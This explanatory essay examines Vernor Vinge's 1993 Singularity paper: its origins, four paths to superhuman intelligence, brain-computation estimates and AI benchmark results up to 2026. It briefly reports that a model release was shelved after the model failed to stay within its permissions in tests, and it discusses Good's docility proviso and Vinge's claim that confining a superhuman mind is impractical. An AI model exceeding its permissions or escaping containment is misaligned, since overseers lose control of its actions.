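# Vernor Vinge's "The Coming Technological Singularity": Four Paths to Superhuman Intelligence

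## The 1993 essay and the ideas behind it

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* is an essay about the creation of superhuman intelligence and its consequences. Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, presented it at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity and named four ways it could happen: artificial intelligence (AI), computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Other writers had discussed very intelligent machines before him, but the term "the Singularity" became familiar largely because of Vinge.

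### How Vinge came to the idea

Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, he retired to write full-time. He had been publishing stories since 1965. The hero of one of the earliest, "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, March 1966), is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to a human level by linking his brain to a computer.

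A human author can describe the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence because the author already has human intelligence. An equal step up from human intelligence is much harder to write about, and Vinge came to see this as a practical problem for his trade. He told the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons that he liked writing "hard" science fiction, which tries to keep to known science, and also liked stories with the grand sweep of Olaf Stapledon, the British author of cosmic histories. These tastes conflicted because, if technology was going to produce superhuman minds fairly soon, interstellar and even interplanetary empires probably belonged to a time after humans.

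Vinge raised the idea of the Singularity at AAAI-82, the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and published it in an opinion column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own essays, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Judging from the passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, the column contains most of his later argument in brief. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", and that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole and added that it already troubled a number of science-fiction writers. He told Strange Horizons that the basic idea had not changed substantially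 since 1981, but that he had changed how much weight he gave to the different technologies that might bring it about.

In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided having to depict the Singularity by having his characters skip it. They travel from the near future into the far future inside fields that stop time. They emerge on an Earth from which the rest of humanity has long since disappeared, and have to guess what happened. Even the last few years before the disappearance are hard for them to follow. In the early twenty-third century, one group was learning to distil antimatter from the Sun, and people only two years later found such projects dull.

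### The symposium and the versions of the text

Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted speculative, far-term ideas and invited keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two different fields. The speakers were Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality. The contributed papers ranged from a rocket-engine simulator to a proposal for colonising the Milky Way, so a paper on the end of the human era was less out of place than one might expect at a NASA symposium.

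NASA printed the essay in the proceedings (Conference Publication 10129), and Vinge put the same text on his university web page with permission for anyone to copy it whole. A slightly changed version followed in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. A shorter text that Vinge titled *Technological Singularity* (1993) is very likely this magazine version. It has no abstract, so it lacks the essay's best-known sentences, which predict that humanity will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after.

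Some of the other cuts affect the substance. In the NASA text of March 1993, Vinge wrote that progress with the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He supported this by saying that computer systems of the day would probably break down under their own complexity without the help that administrators got from USENET, an early network of discussion groups. The shorter text keeps the statement that the Internet was progressing fastest among the projects he listed, but omits the forecast and the remark about USENET. It also omits a moral rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors. Vinge remembered the rule from the 1960s and attributed it to the statistician I. J. Good, but could not trace it.

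Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013) appears in Max More and Natasha Vita-More's anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. It mostly follows the shorter wording, but restores Good's rule and adds later notes, one dated 2003. Two of the notes change the argument. In one, Vinge concedes that the 1993 essay had left out what he now considered the strongest objection, that engineers might build computers with enough raw power and still be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. In the other, he distinguishes a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or more than a century. He thought planning would be very hard in a hard takeoff and much more feasible in a soft one.

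### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge quotes earlier sources for both the word "singularity" and the idea of a superhuman machine. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. It seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which people's way of life could not stay the same. Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann does not mention intelligence greater than human, and Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress.

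The essay's idea of a superhuman mind comes from Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this forecast without comment in 1993, less than eight years before the century ended.

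Vinge complained that Good had captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good still pictured the machine as an invention that people could use if they kept it docile. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This is a little hard on Good, whose proviso about docility shows that he had noticed the problem. Vinge was more generous after he reread the paper for his later notes. Good had also suggested that a symbiosis of people and machines might be a step on the way, and had proposed the human-computer chess teams that Vinge put forward in 1993 as a project of his own.

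Vinge made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity, whereas von Neumann, in Ulam's account, had described only accelerating change. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He cited the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicted an end of progress, for this lesser outcome. Stent had accepted that intelligence beyond the human would be enough to break his projections, so the two men disagreed less about what such intelligence would do than about whether it would arrive. Vinge also went beyond Good, whose explosion starts from a machine, by proposing that the Singularity could start from a person, or from a large group of people and computers working as one.

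### What the terms mean

Vinge used "superhuman intelligence" to mean intelligence greater than that of any human, whether or not it is in a machine. He distinguished a weak form, a mind of human quality that runs much faster, from a strong form that is better in kind. The Singularity is the point at which technology creates superhuman intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. Vinge would not have applied the term to a technology that made the future very hard to forecast but produced no new kind of mind. In 1998 he agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even nanotechnology, which means building materials and devices at the scale of atoms, would not lead to a singularity unless superintelligence came with it. Without superintelligence, tools and design problems would grow so complex that overall progress would level off.

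That exchange comes from Vinge's replies to critics, whose comments the economist Robin Hanson had collected. Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is milder than his explanation of the name in a 1995 *Wired* interview, where he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the point. Elon University has archived the interview in its collection of predictions about the Internet.

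In the 1998 replies, Vinge also explained that he did not expect intelligence, the speed of progress or any other quantity to become infinite, as many readers had inferred from the word "singularity". He meant only a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In mathematics, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. Physicists apply the term to the heart of a black hole, where their models give a gravitational pull that approaches infinity. The 1993 wording is consistent with Vinge's explanation, because it described an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. Vinge conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He rather liked "the transcendence"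 as a substitute, although that word has religious associations.

Intelligence amplification, or IA, is Vinge's name for reaching superhuman intelligence through networks and interfaces that extend people, rather than by building a stand-alone AI. He thought it was already under way, mostly unrecognised by its developers, because every improvement in people's ability to find and share information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. The example shows that even modest gains can count as IA. A top score on a test written for unaided humans falls far short of the kind of mind that would make existing models of the future fail, and Vinge did not claim that such a team had reached the Singularity.

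### The four paths and the argument

Vinge listed the paths as follows:

- Developers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so close that one can reasonably regard the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

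IA covers the networks and the interfaces. Biology gets very little space in the essay beyond its line in the list.

Vinge's argument starts from the claim that at least one of these paths will succeed, and he treats their number as a further reason for confidence. But four paths offer little more security than one if the same obstacle can block them all. Vinge said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in later notes he added that the biological path does too, indirectly. A long stall in hardware progress would therefore hold back all four. He described a world in which performance levelled off in the early 2000s, nothing ever woke up, and people lived in a golden age that was also the end of progress. He thought this less likely than a singularity. Extrapolating from the steady improvement of previous decades, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence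 came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued that once superhuman intelligence exists, progress will speed up, because greater minds will drive research faster than people can. He saw no reason why their products should not include still greater minds, each arriving after a shorter interval than the one before. At the Singularity, he wrote, "a new reality rules" and people have to give up their existing models, so prediction beyond it fails. For the months after that point, he could offer only an analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals.

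Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work merely leaves it to someone else. He also thought it impractical to build a superhuman mind and then keep it confined. But he wrote that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things," and he thought the people who start the Singularity have some freedom to choose its initial conditions.

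The two claims to which Vinge reduced his position in 1998 do not concern speed or assert that nobody can stop the process. A critic who showed that the transition would take decades, or that governments could delay it, would therefore weaken the 1993 essay but not those two claims. Vinge had also become more cautious by then. He agreed with Bostrom that the Singularity was one scenario among several, though still one of the more likely, whereas the 1993 abstract had stated flatly that the human era would end.

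Vinge's advice to choose good starting conditions is hard to reconcile with the failure of prediction, because someone who cannot foresee the outcome has little basis for preferring one start to another. He admitted that it "may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". He had favored IA because it would at least let people take part in what was coming, and he had hoped that working through it would yield some clearly safer approaches. By the end of that discussion he had given up this hope. Amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", with millions of years of evolved competitiveness behind them, and a mind built from nothing might turn out to be more benign. He recommended the IA projects only because they might give people more options.

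## The first path: superhumanly intelligent computers

AI comes first in Vinge's list of paths, and his dates rest largely on the growth in computer power that it would need. He also promoted intelligence amplification, partly because people who spoke of superhuman minds usually thought only of AI projects. He reasoned that if a machine can equal a human mind, a better machine will soon follow. The first requirement is hardware, and he thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence before computers had the raw power of a human brain. The software would then take many false starts and much experimentation, so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He mentioned one exception, a human-equivalent mind that ran very slowly on weaker machines, but called it far-fetched.

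The essay gives one sentence to the claim that machines smarter than humans would soon follow machines that equal them. Faster hardware partly supports this, since a program that matches a person today will outpace that person on a later computer. But greater speed gives only weak superhumanity, and Vinge doubted that it could produce a qualitatively better mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. To cover qualitatively better minds, the claim also needs Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

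The philosopher Max More disputed this step in the 1998 exchange of comments, finding human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge answered that most people he had met found human-level machines harder to believe in than what came after them. The history of chess supports Vinge. By 1993, as he noted at the time, programs already played better than almost all humans, and four years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But chess is one narrow skill, and human engineers improved the programs.

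### What "awake" means, and the objections of Searle and Penrose

The first path calls for computers that are "awake", a word that Vinge put in quotation marks and never defined. It could mean that the machine has conscious experiences, or only that it can do what an alert person can do. Some of his wording suggests consciousness. He wrote of "self-aware machines" and imagined a startled researcher protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic. But his argument depends only on ability, because a machine that designed better chips would speed up progress whether or not it was conscious. By 1998 Vinge had separated the two, suggesting that the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a human, while unconscious processes did the superhuman work.

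A decade before Vinge's essay, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, observed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that when computers do things no person could do without thinking, most people suspect the thought is only an illusion. Someone who holds this view can accept any level of performance and still deny that the machine is awake.

Vinge named two critics of the idea that machines can have minds, the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. He did not set out their arguments, but he conceded that if either was right, there might never be a Singularity. He conceded too much to Searle, whose argument is about whether machines can understand and does not limit what they can do.

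Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) describes a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room, answering written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their shape and has no access to their meaning. Defenders of AI usually reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and would still understand no Chinese. Some critics say that the memorised rules would support a second mind in the same head, and others say that a program needs a robot body to connect its symbols to things in the world. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. But Searle stipulated that the room's answers were good,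 so a machine could lack understanding in Searle's sense and still outdo its designers at engineering.

Penrose's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) would limit what machines can do. It starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements expressed in it. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their thinking cannot consist of running a fixed set of rules. He suggested that undiscovered physics in the brain explains this ability. The standard reply is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians have no way to establish this for rules as complicated as those that might govern a human brain. Mathematicians also make mistakes, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a fallible program from matching a fallible person. Even if Penrose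 were right about mathematical insight, it would not follow that computers could not surpass people in science or engineering.

### The 1992 workshop and the size of the gap

Vinge took his range of hardware estimates from "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Danny Hillis had co-founded the company while he was a student at MIT. According to MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), its motto was "building a machine that will be proud of us". Vinge remarked that people who attended a workshop with that title were unlikely to agree with Penrose or Searle. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in non-biological material and that algorithms are central to minds. Vinge knew of the discussion through a personal communication, so the essay gives no count of how many people held each view.

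The participants disagreed about how much computing the brain does. A minority thought the brain was at most a thousand times as powerful as the largest computers of 1992. Most accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be as much as ten billion times as powerful as those computers.

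Converting these positions to years makes them easier to compare. If performance doubles every 18 months, closing a gap of a factor of N takes 1.5 × log₂(N) years. Since log₂(10) is about 3.3, each factor of ten takes about five years.

| View at the workshop | Size of the gap | Doublings needed | Years | Hardware parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three orders of magnitude | up to 10³ | up to 10 | up to 15 | by 2007 |
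| Moravec's ten to forty years | about 10² to 10⁸ | 7 to 27 | 10 to 40 | 2002 to 2032 |
| As much as ten orders of magnitude | up to 10¹⁰ | up to 33 | up to 50 | by 2042 |

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 nearly matches the majority's range. If hardware parity must come first and the software then takes years of experiment, his window fits the early part of that range much better than the late part.

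The dates depend heavily on the doubling time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. A ten-billionfold gap takes 66 years to close at the slowest rate and 33 at the fastest.

If hardware kept improving steadily, even the largest gap would delay parity only to about 2042. Vinge wrote that with a gap this large "we might never see a Singularity", but he was also assuming the stall in hardware from his golden-age scenario. He blamed that stall on engineers' inability to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

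Hardware progress did not level off in the early 2000s. The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993, was a CM-5 built by Thinking Machines. It reached 59.7 gigaflop/s, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations per second, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. In November 2026 the leader was LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, which reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Top speed thus grew about 37 million times in just over 33 years, doubling every 16 months on average. Growth at the top has lately slowed, and the November list had fewer new systems than any before it. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up the available chips and memory,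 which is not the kind of stagnation Vinge had in mind.

### How much computing does a brain do?

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he first estimated the brain's computing power in the 1970s by counting its switching operations, arriving at 10¹² per second. He raised the estimate to 10¹³ in *Mind Children* (1988), the source Vinge cited, and to 10¹⁴ by 1998.

The later figures start from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood and robot-vision programs do something similar. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second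 for the whole brain. Moravec checked this against Deep Blue, whose specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

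Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He gave the retina method less weight because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. He relied more on estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Based on these, he considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and less than 10% likely that the task needed more than 10²¹. These estimates assume the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

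Other recent figures are near the top of that range or above it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, notes that estimates in the literature run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question has no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) models the brain at between 86 petaflop/s and 1.72 exaflop/s, and gives 6.24 exaflop/s in a further calculation. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at 10¹⁸ in a table.

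| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Fastest machine of June 1993 | Fastest machine of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | 17 times too slow | 2.2 million times faster |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 170 times too slow | 220,000 times faster |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 1,700 times too slow | 22,000 times faster |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 17,000 times too slow | 2,200 times faster |
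| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 170,000 times too slow | 220 times faster |
| *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 10¹⁸ | 17 million times too slow | 2.2 times faster |
| Ten orders above the 1993 machine | 6 × 10²⁰ | 10 billion times too slow | 270 times too slow |

The comparison is rough, because Moravec counted computer instructions and the supercomputer rankings count arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. AI programs use much shorter numbers, which the same chips process far faster. Lux, a new American machine, reaches 317 petaflop/s on 64-bit numbers but has a peak speed of 40 exaflop/s on 4-bit ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The choice of number format alone changes the result more than a hundredfold.

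The last row of the table represents the workshop participants who thought that single neurons might be very powerful computers. It falls close to the 10²¹ that Carlsmith considered unlikely to be necessary. Biologists still disagree about how much computation a single neuron does. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, argues that each neuron has roughly the processing capacity of an entire neural network model of the 1990s. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that detailed models of human cortical neurons are harder for artificial networks to imitate than those of rat neurons. But Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, analysed recordings from several species and brain regions and found that simple models, which treat each input to a neuron separately and ignore combinations, explain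 most of the variation in the neuron's activity. Lynn's result does not exclude complicated computation in some neurons, but it makes a ten-billionfold gap harder to defend. Fitch's comparison would raise the estimates, but not obviously by that much.

A brain-sized computation also needs more than raw speed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identify memory capacity and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain. LineShine, for example, reached 22 petaflop/s on a second benchmark that depends much more on moving data, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is one hundredth of its headline speed, though still above Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

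By most of these estimates, computer hardware has already surpassed the brain. Moravec noted that by the early 2000s several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations per second, his 1988 figure for the brain. Human-level AI did not follow, which is consistent with Vinge's expectation that the software would require further experiments on even more powerful machines. This is only weak support for his view, because he never said how long the experiments would take, so almost any delay would have been consistent with it.

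Moravec explained more specifically that AI researchers could not get time on such machines, and he thought it absurd to use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when there were millions of people already. He expected AI to wait until about $1,000 bought enough power, sometime in the 2020s. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, about $10,000 bought a graphics chip that performed 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the price was falling roughly as Moravec had forecast. But he underestimated what people would spend. According to ITPro, the two largest AI data centres in November 2026 together had the computing power of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, that is about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, enough to cover even the ten-order gap. The companies can afford this because one trained model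 serves many customers.

These centres are so large partly because AI developers need computing power to train a system as well as to run it, and training takes far more. A simple estimate of when hardware will match the brain leaves training out. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. This gives a concrete reason for Vinge's guess that successful software would require hardware well beyond the brain's power.

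### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

By 1998 Vinge thought that if the first path failed, the most likely reason would be that programmers could not make use of plentiful hardware. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why superhuman machines had obviously been impossible, using a rule Vinge called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under the Counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory.

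In symbols, E = k log₁₀ H, where E is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant. Multiplying H by a thousand adds 3k to E, whatever the starting point. If H begins at 1,000 in some unit, E is 3k. A thousandfold gain in H doubles E to 6k, the next raises it by half to 9k, and the one after that by a third to 12k. With hardware doubling every 18 months, each step takes 15 years. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces only linear growth in the software's effectiveness, not runaway growth.

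Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his own wording a bungle because it did not say how to measure the effectiveness of software. But he described a future in which something like it held. Large projects would keep failing, and the coming Year 2000 bug would be only the first famous case. In a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) named this future "Legacy Software Forever". Programs would grow more bloated for less and less benefit, and the failure to manage complexity would eventually hold back the research needed for better hardware.

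He also proposed a way to tell which future was coming. If people went on building systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, "biological" methods, the Singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. In his 2005 talk, he listed neural networks among the methods for which hardware might finally be good enough, and suggested that programming would come to resemble training or teaching. He expected such software to waste far more computing resources than even the worst programmers of 2005 did.

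That is a fair description of deep learning, the method behind nearly all leading AI systems today. Engineers build a network of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, rather than writing out the rules a system follows. A training procedure then adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network does well on a very large number of examples. The connections usually start at random values, and language models usually choose each word partly by chance. Vinge's timing was also good, as Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with a deep network in 2012, fourteen years after he offered his sign. Moravec foresaw the same shift. In 1998 he noted that text-recognition programs had gone from hand-written rules to learned ones as computers became faster, and he expected large factory computers to do the training for many small robots.

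Vinge's sign did appear, but it proves less than he hoped, because it shows only that engineers found a way around the limits of software designed by hand. Learned software could have limits of its own, and one well-known measurement looks rather like the Counterpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's prediction error is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05th power of the computing used to train it. Ten times the computing cuts the error by about 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29%. Over that range the curve is close to logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computing gives a similar small improvement.

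Whether this progress is slow depends on what one measures, and Vinge admitted that his rule left this open. A small drop in average error can let a program finish a task that it would otherwise have failed halfway through.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the increase over those 29 months was roughly fifty- to sixtyfold. The Counterpoint would have allowed only a fixed increment,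 so it fails badly if effectiveness means the length of a task. However, better algorithms and larger budgets contributed to the gain along with better chips.

METR has since estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A long time horizon also doesn't show that a model is dependable, since by definition the model fails half of the tasks at that length.

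Progress in mathematics has been even faster. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and the later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

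ARC-AGI-3, a test built by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player must work out. People find this easy and can solve every environment, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for that model from the same day, which differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The higher score shows what Astra can do with support built for it, but the lower one is a better guide to whether AI can cope with unfamiliar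 situations as people do, because people take the test without special equipment.

The failures come mostly in longer and less well-defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's own agents completed. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its permissions in internal tests.

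The best systems are therefore better than nearly all people, and on some tasks perhaps everyone, at hard problems whose answers can be checked. They also do in minutes much software work that takes a skilled person hours. People are still better at judging the quality of research and at completing long projects without supervision. They also learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment more reliably on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. None of these results is evidence about whether the systems are awake in the sense of having experiences.

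## The second path: networks of computers and people that "wake up"

In Vinge's second path, large computer networks "and their associated users" would together form a superhuman entity. At first, most of its intelligence would come from the users, so nobody would need to build a computer as intelligent as a person. The network would combine what the users know quickly enough for the whole to do things that no member could do alone. Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people.

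### USENET, teams and the Internet

Vinge's main example was USENET, whose discussions passed from computer to computer around the world. A system administrator could describe a fault there, and a stranger who had dealt with the same fault might post the remedy for everyone to read. Vinge called this a "group mind" and claimed that computer systems would have broken down without it, though he gave no measurements to support the claim. USENET did have one feature he was looking for, since the group knew far more than any administrator in it. It was much weaker as a mind, because it mostly helped questions reach people who already had the answers, and it could not choose a goal and pursue it.

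Vinge hoped for more from small teams on local networks. Software for such teams, called groupware, was already a popular product. He suggested that designers treat the team as a "combination organism" and invent a "Rules of Order" for it. The software might keep a group focused on its task better than a meeting does, and let members contribute expertise without their egos getting in the way. He limited the proposal to teams with a shared project, and warned that in politics the automation would only enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

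Vinge borrowed his picture of the Internet as a whole from the biologist Lynn Margulis, who described all life on Earth as a processor of data. In a 1996 essay reprinted with his replies to critics, he said he was impressed that very different types of bacteria exchange genes directly, so a gene that defeats an antibiotic can spread to bacteria that did not evolve it. Even bacteria that lose a competition often pass on useful genes. He compared the bacteria to a four-billion-year-old library of solutions with its own search engine. He thought the Internet was repeating this process a million times faster, with millions of intelligent people as its agents.

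This is largely why he thought the Internet might produce the Singularity before anything else. Its connections, bandwidth, archives and computers were growing together, and he took its anarchic growth as evidence of its potential. But faster connections do not make the users think faster. A million times the speed of bacterial evolution is also less impressive than it sounds, since human culture outpaced evolution long before computers. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, acknowledged part of the problem, which is that the human side has only a few billion people, however good the network becomes, while the machine side has much more room to grow. A network that relied on that growth would depend increasingly on progress in AI.

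### Metaman and the global brain

*Metaman* (1993), by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, came out a few months after Vinge's talk and is the fullest account of people and networks as one being. Stock argued that humanity and its technology already form a "superorganism", a community so tightly connected that it counts as a single living thing. Its parts are people, machines, crops and domestic animals. Stock included machines for the same reason that a shell is part of a snail, although the shell is not alive.

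In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, his review of the book, Moravec described travellers, post and electronic messages as Metaman's nervous system, and libraries, data banks and people's minds as its memory. Most of its decisions emerge from many separate choices in markets, politics and engineering. The whole can do things far beyond any member, such as organising an international response to a disease or studying how to divert an asteroid. Stock thought that Metaman already "thinks" in this sense, through the networks of science, business and government, and that it might eventually develop a planetary consciousness.

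The comparison of society to an organism goes back at least to Aristotle, according to *The Global Superorganism*, by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. Kirkus Reviews called the idea "by no means original" in its review of *Metaman*. In the usual version, the army is the immune system and the government is the brain. Such comparisons show that a society has specialised parts that depend on one another, but that isn't enough to show that it is intelligent, because the same is true of a tree.

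Heylighen's research on the "global brain" went further by proposing a way for the network itself to learn. Connections between neurons tend to strengthen when the neurons are active together. In *Algorithms for the Self-Organization of Distributed, Multi-User Networks* (1996), Johan Bollen and Heylighen applied a similar rule to web pages. They built a small web of 150 common English nouns with random initial links and asked visitors to move from each word to the one that seemed most related. Each choice strengthened the link used and, to a lesser degree, the reverse link. If a visitor went from A to B to C, the program also strengthened a direct link from A to C. The links came to reflect people's word associations, although no visitor had designed the pattern. The network stored knowledge from many people but could not yet use it to solve problems.

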